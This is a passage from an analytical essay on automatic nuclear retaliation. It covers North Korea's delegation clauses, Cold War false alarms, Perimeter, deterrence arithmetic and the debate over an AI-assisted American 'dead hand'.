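Lee Sangkyu, of South Korea's state defence research institute, took the opposite view in *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network. He thought it excessive to read the clause as delegation and compared the clause to Perimeter, which he described as launching its command missile automatically. Most of the testimony about Perimeter suggests that the launch is not automatic. Lee also presented a North Korean version as a long-term aim that would depend on the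 country's technology, so he and Panda disagree more about North Korea's future direction than about the situation in 2022.

A constitutional revision has since strengthened Panda's reading. South Korea's unification ministry released the revised text on 6 May 2026. Article 89 puts the nuclear forces under Kim's command and provides that he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces to the state nuclear command organization", as translated in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026). Kim appoints that organization's members. *Quick Take* (2026), published by 38 North, a website on North Korean affairs, likewise describes delegation as an option for Kim. North Korea posted the full text itself in November, as Reddy (2026) reported, so readers no longer have to rely on a South Korean copy.

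Most reports date the revision to March 2026, but 38 North's *Consolidating Kim's Rule* (2026) notes that the text combines three rounds of amendments made since September 2023, so the delegation clause may be older. Bulin, in *North Korea's constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, calls the changes a likely response to the American seizure of Venezuela's president in January 2026 and the killing of Iran's supreme leader in February. Those events may have increased Kim's fears, but they would not explain a clause written before them. The 2022 law also came more than three years earlier, when South Korea already had plans for strikes on the North's leadership.

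According to Bulin, North Korea's new constitution lets Kim delegate nuclear authority, while the word "automatically" appears in the 2022 nuclear law. Some coverage in May gave the impression that the constitution itself orders an automatic strike, but the provision that Fox News quoted as newly updated matches the 2022 law almost word for word. The two documents can work together, since Kim can delegate the authority and the law sets out what the people who receive it must do. Park Won-gon, a professor in Seoul, told Kwon (2026), in *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers*, that a response could then go ahead even if Kim could not make a decision.

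So the law probably means a standing order, although its wording doesn't rule out an automated system or show what officers would do. Davenport describes the parliament as largely symbolic and doubts that the law would constrain the leadership if it wanted another policy. The law is also a public threat, and North Korea benefits if its enemies believe the most alarming interpretation.

North Korea's arrangement works only if someone in the command organisation survives and can reach the launchers. The Institute for the Study of War notes that mobile missiles sent to remote areas to escape destruction may lose contact with their commanders. Delegating launch authority helps with this problem but weakens Kim Jong Un's control of the weapons, and outsiders do not know whether he would accept that.

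North Korea's automatic retaliation clause could also lead to a nuclear strike even if no one had tried to destroy the country's leadership. Jun Bong-geun, a South Korean security scholar, argues in APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* that the clause raises the risk of use by accident or miscalculation, especially because the law requires weapons to be ready in all conditions and the safeguards are probably poor. South Korea's "Kill Chain" plan adds to the danger because it calls for striking first when a northern attack looks imminent. If Seoul misread an exercise as preparation for an attack and hit a headquarters with conventional missiles, it could create the condition for nuclear retaliation.

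### What the other nuclear states have disclosed

France has not said publicly who would order retaliation if an attack killed its president. China places its nuclear forces under the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, but has not said who would act if the commission's leaders died. China long kept most warheads apart from their missiles and planned to absorb an attack before retaliating, but the Pentagon believes it is now preparing for launch on warning.

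India announced in 2003 that it had approved alternative chains of command for retaliation, but did not name anyone in them. In Pakistan, nuclear decisions are made by the National Command Authority, a committee of civilian and military leaders. APLN links this arrangement to the country's weak early warning. It is not publicly known whether Pakistani officers would receive advance authority in a war. Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons and has not disclosed who would control them.

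No public evidence shows that any of these five states has a machine that can order retaliation. This is only modest reassurance, since the United States kept Eisenhower's instructions secret for almost forty years. But the states whose arrangements are best known have usually tried to ensure retaliation through people and survivable forces, using machines to transmit the order.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Degree of automation |
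|---|---|---|
| US predelegation | Senior commanders, under written conditions | None in the decision |
| US airborne command posts | The president or a successor, or a general with delegated authority | Aircraft can launch missiles by radio after people give the order |
| Emergency Rocket Communications System | Whoever issued the order before the command missile took off | The missile repeats a recorded order, and crews carry it out |
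| British sealed letters | The prime minister in advance, or the submarine commander if the letter leaves it to him | None in the decision |
| US missile submarines | The president or a successor, if necessary days later | None in the decision |
| Perimeter | Leaders who switch it on, then probably officers in a bunker | Sensors and link checks set the conditions, and silo missiles can launch without their crews |
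| North Korea's law and constitution | Kim in advance, then probably the command organisation | Undisclosed, but more probably a standing order than a machine |

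## False alarms and failures of automated weapons

American, Soviet and Russian warning systems have falsely indicated a nuclear attack several times. The causes included the rising moon, a test program, a faulty chip, sunlight on clouds and a research rocket. In each case people recognised the error before anyone launched a weapon. A machine given the same data might have fired in some of these incidents, depending on which of the data it used and what other conditions had to be met.

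### American alarms, 1960 to 1980

In 1960 the United States opened a radar station at Thule, in Greenland, to detect Soviet missiles crossing the Arctic. The station sent its data to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses warnings of attack. On 5 October, days after the radar began operating, the rising moon set off the highest alarm level at NORAD. Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* records an echo in the radar's lower beam and another in its upper beam 20 minutes later. A missile would have moved between the beams much faster, and the computer predicted no points of impact, so the staff treated the alarm as false.

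Other accounts are more dramatic. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) reports that the signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, and that some versions describe panic. The calmer version has better support. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues), a study for the Pentagon, also found that NORAD and Strategic Air Command (SAC) both treated the alarm as false. If the 99.9 per cent figure is genuine, it shows that such ratings can be misleading. The radar had correctly detected something large coming over the horizon, but its designers had not thought of the moon. Engineers filtered out the moon's echoes and then had to deal with false alarms from passing vehicles, maintenance equipment and orbiting satellites.

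The alarm of 9 November 1979 looked more like a real attack because it came from software written to imitate one. NORAD was testing the software on a computer connected to the warning system, and the simulated attack appeared on live displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation.

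Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the test software had reached the warning displays for reasons nobody could explain. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but there was no money for one.

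The best-known story about the 9 November alarm may actually describe the alarm of 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call at three in the morning about 250 Soviet missiles, then another about 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates these calls to 9 November, but the political scientist Scott Sagan's history of nuclear accidents puts that day's alarm at 8.50 in the morning. The June alarm began at 2.26 a.m. in Washington, and its missile counts rose from the hundreds to about two thousand.

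The June alarm came from a communications unit that passed NORAD's data to the other command posts. To check the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. Hart and Goldwater's (1980) report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, found that a faulty chip had randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

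The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter, describes what followed. SAC's display showed 2 missiles and then 200, and within two minutes bomber crews had orders to start their engines. After six minutes the display showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and later 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed. NORAD's own display, which received its data by another route, showed no missiles, and neither did the satellites or radars. Officers suspected an error from the start, but they took 32 minutes to close the last conference call. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off even after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because the procedure had already begun.

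Engineers then installed a program to detect the error if it recurred. When it did on 6 June, the program failed to detect it, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in no way" had the United States come close to nuclear war on either day. Their evidence supports that conclusion, but it also shows that the fault was easy to spot. The numbers followed no logical pattern and different command posts saw different attacks, whereas the simulated attack of 1979 had been more consistent.

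Their report also counts lesser alerts. In the 18 months to the end of June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and equipment changes. They held another 147, about two a week, to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. Only four alerts led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff:

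- On 3 October 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine missile.
- On 9 November 1979, the simulated attack appeared on the live displays.
- On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in training, and the possible path of one took in Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski.
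- On 3 June 1980, the chip failed.

No alert had ever led to a missile attack conference, which brings in the president, so the 147 evaluations were routine work rather than near misses. The few that went further could still frighten the people involved. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, took the call at four in the morning on 3 October. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he wondered how to use the four or five minutes he had left.

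### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new Oko early-warning satellites registered the launch of one American missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre near Moscow, decided within about five minutes that the alarm was false and reported it as such. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars detected no missiles. Investigators traced the error to sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the satellites had registered as the heat of rocket engines.

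During the 1983 false alarm, Petrov's job was to judge the satellite data and report to his superiors, and he could not launch anything himself. If he had endorsed the warning, the General Staff and the Soviet leader would still have had to act on it, and the radars might have contradicted it first. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) goes too far when it repeats the popular version, in which only Petrov's doubt stopped a Soviet launch. When an American group honoured Petrov at the United Nations in 2006, Russia's mission there said that nobody would have decided on nuclear use from the data of a single system.

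Russia has an interest in presenting its procedures as safe, and a rule of this kind does not show what frightened people would have done. A declassified American review, quoted by The World, concluded that Soviet leaders in 1983 believed the United States might be preparing a first strike. The decision would have fallen to Yuri Andropov, who was ill. Petrov stopped the false warning early, and nobody knows whether someone else would have stopped it if he had not. Many details of that night come only from interviews he gave years later.

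On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* describes how Russian radar operators mistook it for an American submarine-launched missile. A single missile made some military sense because one warhead exploding high above Russia could have blinded the radars before a larger attack. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. After tracking the rocket for several minutes, officers concluded that it was not heading for Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

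Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Specialists disagree about how serious the alarm was. Yeltsin had a political reason to appear in command, because his army was fighting badly in Chechnya. The radar had detected a real object with a plausible flight path, so better sensors alone might not have prevented the mistake.

### What is missing from the record

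Writers who list near misses choose dramatic cases, and governments hide others. Brown advised Carter to make the June 1980 repairs "with a minimum of publicity". A six-second false alarm on 28 May, caused by the same unit, did not become public until 2012. Before June 1980 NORAD kept no records of false messages caused by its own equipment, although its spokesmen guessed there were two or three a year. Only two of the well-known false alarms were Soviet or Russian, which may reflect secrecy more than reliability.

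The harmless endings do not prove that the danger was small. If each of the five main incidents (1960, 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995) had the same independent chance *p* of ending in a launch, the chance that all five ended harmlessly would be (1 − *p*)⁵. This is about 95 per cent if *p* is 1 per cent and about 50 per cent if *p* is 13 per cent, so five harmless endings are only weak evidence for the lower risk over the higher one. The list is also biased, because people can compile it only if none of the alarms has destroyed their society.

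No one can rerun the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 under worse conditions. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, Sagan thinks officials might have launched bombers, or done something worse, if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

### Two imagined machines

The incidents are still useful for testing a design. A hypothetical warning machine would launch missiles as soon as it received a report of an attack. A Perimeter-type machine would launch them only if it had already been activated, it had detected nuclear explosions, its communication links had been lost and the bunker officers consented.

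| Incident | False indication | What exposed the error | When the warning machine would fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, 1960 | Highest alarm level, with echoes at least 20 minutes apart | No predicted impacts | If the alarm level is enough |
| Test program, 1979 | Large attack, for about 6 minutes | Satellites showed no missiles | If it uses data from the command-post displays |
| Faulty chip, 3 June 1980 | 2 to 2,020 missiles, on and off for about half an hour | Blank sensors and inconsistent displays | If it uses data from SAC's or the Pentagon's display |
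| Oko satellites, 1983 | Five missiles, for some minutes | Too few missiles, and none on radar | If satellite data are enough |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | One possible submarine missile, for some minutes | A path away from Russia | If one missile is enough |

A crude warning machine might therefore have fired in all five cases, while one that took its data straight from the satellites and radars, and fired only if both showed an attack, would probably have fired in none. But the second machine would have to wait about ten minutes for the radars, and an enemy could destroy them first. Its designers would also have to foresee each kind of error. In June 1980, engineers knew exactly what fault they were looking for, but the program they wrote to catch it still failed three days later.

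The Perimeter-type machine would not have triggered a launch in any of the five cases if it measured explosions directly, because no nuclear weapon had exploded. This is true even if somebody had activated it and every link had failed. The 220 missiles that had "already landed" on 3 June 1980 existed only in a computer message, but a machine that accepted such messages as proof of explosions would have registered one of its main conditions as met. Perimeter's reported sensors avoid this weakness by measuring the explosions themselves. The United States also built such sensors for its Bomb Alarm System, which used optical detectors to locate nuclear explosions. Wainstein and colleagues describe the system but mention no connection to a launch mechanism.

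The greater danger for a Perimeter-type machine is a real explosion that is not part of an attack. In January 1968 an American bomber carrying four nuclear weapons crashed near the Thule radar and contaminated the area with plutonium. There was no nuclear explosion, but if there had been one, detectors would have correctly registered it and the base's communications might have failed at the same time. Wentworth repeats a story that the crash cut a bomb-alarm cable and triggered a false report of a nuclear explosion while the base was out of contact. This is weak evidence, because he had heard it from a friend who had since died.

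An accidental explosion could meet Perimeter's conditions only if it disabled the links between the launch system and the General Staff, for instance by happening close to a command centre or an important communications hub. An accident in Greenland would not have cut off Washington in this way. A false alarm on the other side could also give somebody a reason to activate the system beforehand. Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the alarm of November 1979 was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In June 1980 an American defence official could not assure journalists that Soviet officers would never respond to an American alert and start a chain reaction.

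### When separate safeguards fail together

Several conditions protect against a false trigger only if they do not fail for the same reason. Suppose, with invented figures, that during one crisis an active machine has a 0.001 chance of falsely detecting a nuclear explosion and a 0.01 chance of losing its links. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

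The general rule is

P(both) = P(false detection) × P(lost links, given a false detection).

If the same fault causes both failures, the chance that the links fail during a false detection could be close to 1 instead of 0.01. The joint chance then rises to nearly 0.001, or 1 in 1,000, about a hundred times the first estimate. It cannot go higher, because both failures together cannot be more likely than the rarer of the two. If the links failed in half of all false detections, the chance would be 1 in 2,000. The same calculation applies to an accidental explosion, where the sensors work properly but the conclusion that the country is under attack is wrong.

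SAC had a common-cause failure of this kind late in 1961, at the height of the Berlin crisis. A signal indicated trouble at the missile-warning radar stations, and the lines to Colorado were also dead. Separate back-up circuits were supposed to make this impossible, but Fryklund (1962) reported in *4-Minute Nightmare* that they all ran together at the point where the fault occurred. General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, sent his bombers to their runways, and contact returned after about four minutes.

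A solar storm caused another such failure on 23 May 1967. According to CBS News, its bursts first degraded the radio links that SAC would use to reach its aircraft, and then the warning radars. National Geographic reports that officers had less than 30 minutes to decide whether the interference was natural or a Soviet attempt to hide an attack. Neither incident involved a false report of a nuclear explosion. They show that warning and communications can fail together, but not how often all of Perimeter's conditions would be falsely met at once.

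The officers' consent should lower the risk further. If they refused in half of all false cases, a risk of 1 in 1,000 would fall to 1 in 2,000. But their judgement would not be fully independent, because it would rest on the same sensor readings. Power had more information in 1961, when intelligence reports had shown no Soviet preparations. Even if he had launched his bombers, they would have turned back unless ordered to continue, unlike missiles. How much risk of a false trigger a state should tolerate depends on how much deterrence it gains.

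### The Patriot shootdown of 2003

People who can stop an automated weapon from firing may not do so. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado aircraft returning to base, killing both men on board. The system's computer, which classifies approaching objects, had classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the battery's crew fired although they could have withheld fire.

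The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found several causes. The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad, and the Tornado's identification signal was not working, probably because of a power failure. The battery was also waiting for communications equipment that would have connected it to the wider air-defence network, so its crew had less information than usual. They had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had taught them little about recognising false alarms.

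The crew's mistake resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which researchers have studied in experiments. But one accident is not enough evidence to distinguish automation bias from the effects of fear, haste and poor information. The Patriot crew believed a missile was coming at them, and if they were right, waiting could have killed them. Officers in a Perimeter bunker would not save themselves by firing, which should make it easier for them to wait. The board found that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

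## The deterrence case for and against removing human choice

The case for a dead-hand system starts from a weakness in the threat to retaliate. The threat may prevent an attack, but once an attack has happened, firing back cannot save anyone who has already died and may bring further strikes on the survivors. An enemy who follows this reasoning may expect the surviving leaders not to fire back. A machine that retaliates without them would take away that hope, but a fault in it could destroy both countries.

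### Why giving up a choice can help

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argued that a bargainer can gain by destroying his own freedom to back down. A general who burns the bridge behind his army cannot retreat, so the enemy has to believe he will fight. This works only if the enemy knows the bridge is gone. Automatic retaliation applies the same idea to nuclear war, because leaders who cannot prevent retaliation do not need to persuade anyone that they would order it. If the enemy attacks anyway, the retaliation goes ahead even if the leaders no longer want it.

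Schelling also described "the threat that leaves something to chance". Some threats are so terrible that no one would believe a sane person would carry them out deliberately. A state can instead create a risk of disaster that it does not fully control, and press the enemy to give way before the disaster happens. The History News Network illustrates this with two people at the edge of a cliff, each able to drag the other over. A threat to jump is not credible because the person making it would die too, but a threat to take a 60 per cent chance of falling might be.

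A dead-hand system combines the two ideas. It works as a commitment after a real attack, but during a crisis, once switched on, it also creates a risk of a false trigger that neither side controls. Horowitz and colleagues list coercion among the possible motives for automation. A state might automate its launch procedures, or threaten to, in order to frighten an opponent into giving way. But both sides would bear the risk, since a false trigger would bring retaliation on the state that owned the system.

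A more orderly version of the argument appears in War on the Rocks, an online security journal. An automatic device would leave less room for misunderstanding than a human leader does if it responded only to certain enemy acts and the enemy knew which ones. This holds only if the device can recognise those acts correctly.

In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling asked for forces that could survive an attack and could therefore wait, and that would not ignite "like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first sign of alarm. His theory explains why a government might want an automatic threat, but he thought survivable forces were the better answer to false alarms.

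### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme form of automatic retaliation in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). The extract that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014) describes an imaginary computer connected to enough nuclear bombs to destroy the Earth. An attack on the United States would set it off, and nobody could stop it. In the book, Kahn suggested five nuclear explosions over the country as the trigger. Many people at the time assumed that any nuclear war would be total and automatic. Kahn used the machine to show them what they were accepting, not to propose that anyone build it.

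Kahn thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable, according to a summary from the Hudson Institute, the research organisation he helped to found. The Doomsday Machine does very well on most of these criteria, and Kahn was even willing to grant that it would minimise accidents and miscalculations. He still rejected it, objecting in a passage collected in Quotewise's *Herman Kahn* that a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Giving leaders reliable control over the machine did not satisfy him either, because he doubted any country would pay billions to give a few individuals such power over the whole world.

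His objection depends on the difference between the chance of a disaster and its expected harm. A deterrent that halves the chance of war but makes any war ten times as deadly multiplies the expected number of deaths by five.

Perimeter is much more limited than the Doomsday Machine because it can launch only surviving weapons and somebody has to activate it first. It is closer to what Kahn called a Homicide Pact, in which an attack destroys both countries but not the world. Kahn thought this had many of the Doomsday Machine's drawbacks in a less extreme form. In another passage on Quotewise, he warned that the United States must not seem trigger-happy or accident-prone to its enemy. An enemy who expected to die in an accident sooner or later might prefer "a fearful end" to "endless fear" and attack.

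### How certain retaliation has to be

The World Economic Forum (2018) noted that assured retaliation is one of the standard explanations of why the Cold War never became a nuclear war. But retaliation can deter without being certain, and a simple model shows how likely it must seem.

Suppose that an attacker gains *G* if nobody retaliates and loses *L* if somebody does, and that it believes retaliation has a probability of *r*. Its expected result from attacking is

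(1 − *r*)*G* − *rL*.

Holding back has risks too. Schelling compared the problem to a householder with a gun who meets a burglar with a gun. Both might prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks that the other is about to. So suppose that the attacker also believes, with probability *s*, that the other side will strike first if it waits, and that this would cost it *S*. The expected result of waiting is then −*sS*. Attacking looks better when

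(1 − *r*)*G* − *rL* > −*sS*,

which rearranges to

*r* < (*G* + *sS*) / (*G* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the threshold, and retaliation deters if the attacker thinks it more likely than that. With invented values of *G* = 10, *L* = 1,000 and *S* = 900, the threshold depends heavily on fear:

| Attacker's belief that it will be struck first (*s*) | Chance of retaliation needed to deter it |
|---|---|
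| 0 | 1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 23% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 75% | 68% |

In calm times, when neither side expects an attack, a chance of retaliation of about 1 per cent is enough to deter one. Even one missile submarine at sea probably puts the chance well above that, so a dead-hand system would add almost nothing. In a crisis, the same submarine might not be enough. A system that raised the attacker's estimate of the chance of retaliation from 40 to 60 per cent could then prevent an attack that would otherwise have seemed worthwhile. Assured retaliation therefore matters most when each side fears the other, which is also when Soviet officials were supposed to switch Perimeter on.

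Reducing fear can have the same effect as increasing certainty. If the attacker believes the chance of retaliation is only 20 per cent, it still holds back if *s* is below about 21 per cent. A dead-hand system could also reduce this fear, because a state that trusts its second strike has less reason to fire early, so its enemy has less reason to expect an early launch.

A machine could also make an attack more attractive. A launch by a faulty machine would look to its victims exactly like a first strike, so an enemy who distrusted the machine would raise its estimate of *s*. Kahn's warning about seeming accident-prone applies here. With the figures above, each extra percentage point of *s* raises the threshold by about 0.9 of a point, so a machine that added 20 points to *r* would make an attack more attractive if it also added more than about 22 points to *s*.

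This highly simplified model assumes that leaders compare expected results and can put a value on losing a city. It also treats *S* as fixed. The threshold can rise above 100 per cent if being struck first would be much worse than suffering retaliation, as it might be for a state whose first strike could destroy most of the enemy's missiles. No threat would then deter a leader who is sure that an attack is coming.

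In the model, deterrence depends on what the attacker believes about retaliation, and that belief may be wrong. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a 2018 RAND paper by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, emphasizes this. It argues that AI able to track mobile missiles or submarines would weaken the threat of retaliation even if it worked badly, so long as governments believed in it. Geist's later book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), is less pessimistic about keeping forces hidden, because AI can also help a state deceive enemy sensors. If he is right, decoys and concealment could protect a state's ability to strike back, so it would not need to automate the decision. Researchers have used surveys to test the separate question of whether people find an automatic threat more believable.

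### How many false triggers the gain is worth

Suppose now that automation does make attack less likely. The gain has to be larger than the risk that the machine adds. If automation cuts the yearly chance of attack from *a*₀ to *a*₁, and the machine has a yearly chance *f* of a false trigger, then it reduces the expected harm only if

*f* × (harm from a false trigger) < (*a*₀ − *a*₁) × (harm from an attack).

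Suppose, hypothetically, that automation halves the chance of attack from 0.10 to 0.05 per cent a year, and that a false trigger is as bad as an attack. Automation then reduces expected harm only if the chance of a false trigger is below 0.05 per cent a year, or one in 2,000 years. If a false trigger is twice as bad, the limit falls to one in 4,000 years. A false trigger may be worse, at least for humanity as a whole, because an attack that meets no retaliation destroys one country, whereas a false trigger starts a war in which the other side's forces are intact and its leaders have every reason to use them.

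No state could show by experience that its machine met this limit. At a failure rate of exactly 0.05 per cent a year, the chance of *n* years without a failure is (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent only after about 6,000 years. A state would need that long without a failure to rule out a higher rate with 95 per cent confidence. Perimeter has been in service for less than 42 years. Even if it had been switched on the whole time, its clean record would rule out only a rate above about 7 per cent a year, some 140 times the limit. Because it is normally off, the record is even weaker evidence.

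Engineers would answer that nobody tests an aircraft or a reactor this way. They test the parts and calculate the risk for the whole, but that calculation assumes the parts fail independently. In the earlier example, a single fault that caused both a false detection and dead links raised the risk for each crisis from 1 in 100,000 to nearly 1 in 1,000. A state could stay within the limit while switching the machine on 50 times a year at the lower risk, but only once every two years at the higher one. The result therefore depends mostly on how likely such a shared fault is, which tests of separate parts cannot measure.

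A better reply from defenders of dead-hand systems is that yearly averages hide the best case for them, because a state can leave the machine off until a crisis in which attack is a serious possibility. If switching it on cut the chance of attack during one week of crisis from 5 to 3 per cent, then any false-trigger risk under 2 per cent that week would be worth accepting, on the same assumption that the two disasters are equally bad. Restricting activation to emergencies is thus a real safeguard. But it also means that the machine runs only when forces are on alert, radio traffic is heavy and accidents with weapons are more likely, so its failure rate on quiet days would be a poor guide to the risk in a crisis.

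None of these probabilities comes from data. Nobody knows the yearly chance of a nuclear attack, let alone how much an automatic system would change it. But the arithmetic shows how strict the safety standard becomes when the danger of deliberate attack is already small.

### A deterrent that the enemy had not heard of

In *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds its doomsday device but fails to tell anyone in time, which makes it useless. The real Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, and the outside world learned of it only after the Soviet collapse. By Schelling's reasoning this makes little sense, because a commitment cannot influence an enemy who has not heard of it.

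Thompson's *Wired* article gives a different purpose. People who had worked on Perimeter told him that it was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who received a warning of attack might feel that he had to fire at once or lose the chance. If he knew that retaliation would follow whatever happened to him, he could wait to see whether the warning was true. Perimeter could serve this purpose even if the Americans did not know about it.

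The logic is sound as far as it goes. Suppose that a leader believes a warning is true with probability *w*. He puts a value *V* on retaliating after a real attack and a cost *C* on launching because of a false alarm. If he waits and the attack is real, his forces still retaliate with probability *q*. He should launch at once only if

*w*(1 − *q*)*V* > (1 − *w*)*C*.

Suppose *C* is ten times *V*. If waiting leaves the leader only a 10 per cent chance of retaliating, he launches when he is more than about 92 per cent sure of the warning. If a surviving command system raises that chance to 80 per cent, he needs to be more than 98 per cent sure. When his confidence is between those two levels, Perimeter prevents a launch. This benefit comes from making retaliation possible after the leader's death, which a system with people in the bunker could do about as well as a fully automatic one.

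Even with Perimeter, some leaders would have a reason to fire early, because doing so might destroy enemy missiles still in their silos. A leader who felt safe might also behave more recklessly earlier in the crisis. The claim also comes from men describing their own work long afterwards, who naturally preferred to have built something that prevented war. But it fits what other Soviet witnesses told Hines and colleagues about the pressure to strike first when leaders doubted that their forces would survive. It also explains the secrecy better than deterrence theory does.

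A more ordinary explanation for the secrecy is that an enemy who knew about the command missiles and the bunker could have aimed at them. But secrecy was also dangerous, because American planners who did not know the conditions for a launch could not deliberately avoid meeting them, for instance by sparing the General Staff's communications in a limited strike.

Lowther and McGiffin write in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019) that once the United States knew about Perimeter, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly. If so, disclosure made Perimeter more useful. The claim seems to conflict with Blair's later estimate that American war plans contained about 200 leadership targets in Russia, though a government can announce one policy and plan another.

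An automatic retaliation system can be partly secret. In the threshold model, a rumour of the system would be enough to deter an attack in calm times, when the enemy need only believe there is a 1 per cent chance of retaliation. In a crisis, a rumour would be a poor substitute for firm knowledge, because the enemy would have to believe that retaliation is about as likely as not.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

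Lowther and McGiffin, two American specialists in deterrence, made the best-known modern argument for automation. They worry that newer weapons leave leaders less time to detect an attack and respond, a problem they call attack-time compression. They cite a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. Low-flying stealth cruise missiles might escape detection entirely. The president could then be dead or cut off before anyone had briefed him on the options.

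They considered four options. The United States could build forces able to survive a surprise attack, with land-based missiles on roads and railways instead of in known silos. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. It could place fast weapons near its enemies' borders, so that those enemies felt the same pressure and agreed to negotiate. The fourth option was a command system based on AI. The president would decide beforehand how to answer each kind of attack, and the system would detect the attack, choose among the approved responses and order the launch.

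The proposed American system would be more dangerous than Perimeter. Perimeter's sensors look for nuclear explosions that have already happened, whereas the American system would act on its own assessment of an incoming threat, so a convincing false warning could be enough to make it fire.

Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described Lowther and McGiffin's proposal as giving AI control over the launch button, but their article is more cautious. They write that such a system "may be necessary" and admit that AI's failures are numerous. They point out that a program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, whereas nobody can play through a nuclear war many times to learn from the results. They say their main concern is the shrinking time for decisions, and they care less about which option America chooses.

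O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet*, replied the following month that the new weapons had changed much less than claimed. Over a long distance, Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so the president would have more time, although its exact target is harder to predict. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports, but it can hardly reach the command headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles from submarines could hit Washington with little warning, as they could during the Cold War. An old danger can still be serious, so O'Brien's case on this last point depends on the measures for dispersing leaders that he says have long dealt with it.

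O'Brien's second objection is that the system would lack reliable information in a war. Go players can see every piece on the board, but a wartime enemy would feed false data to American sensors and destroy many of them, along with the communications that link them. A system that reacted to every gap in its data would be liable to fire by mistake. O'Brien asks how one designed to tolerate such gaps would do better than the people it replaced.

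O'Brien does not oppose all automation. He cites the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk*, which the CIA photographed at a nuclear storage site in northern Russia and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis was over. A program that connected such reports quickly could have warned American leaders, who were planning to bomb and invade Cuba, that nuclear warheads had probably arrived there.

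Neither side of this exchange separates two problems that need different remedies. If sensors detect a missile six minutes before it lands, a faster decision might help. If they do not detect it, an AI that waits for a warning will be no more able to respond before impact than the president. Only forces and commanders that can survive the first explosion would help then, and they would also remove most of the need for speed in the first case. O'Brien suggests measures of this kind: mobile command posts, an Air Force One that can refuel in flight, and submarines carrying letters like the British ones. Lowther and McGiffin's first option is another. They object that it means accepting many American deaths before responding, but a dead-hand system would not prevent those deaths either unless its threat deterred the attack.

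Opposition to automatic launch extends beyond people who want fewer nuclear weapons. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) favours bringing AI into the armed forces' study of escalation but judges that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good.

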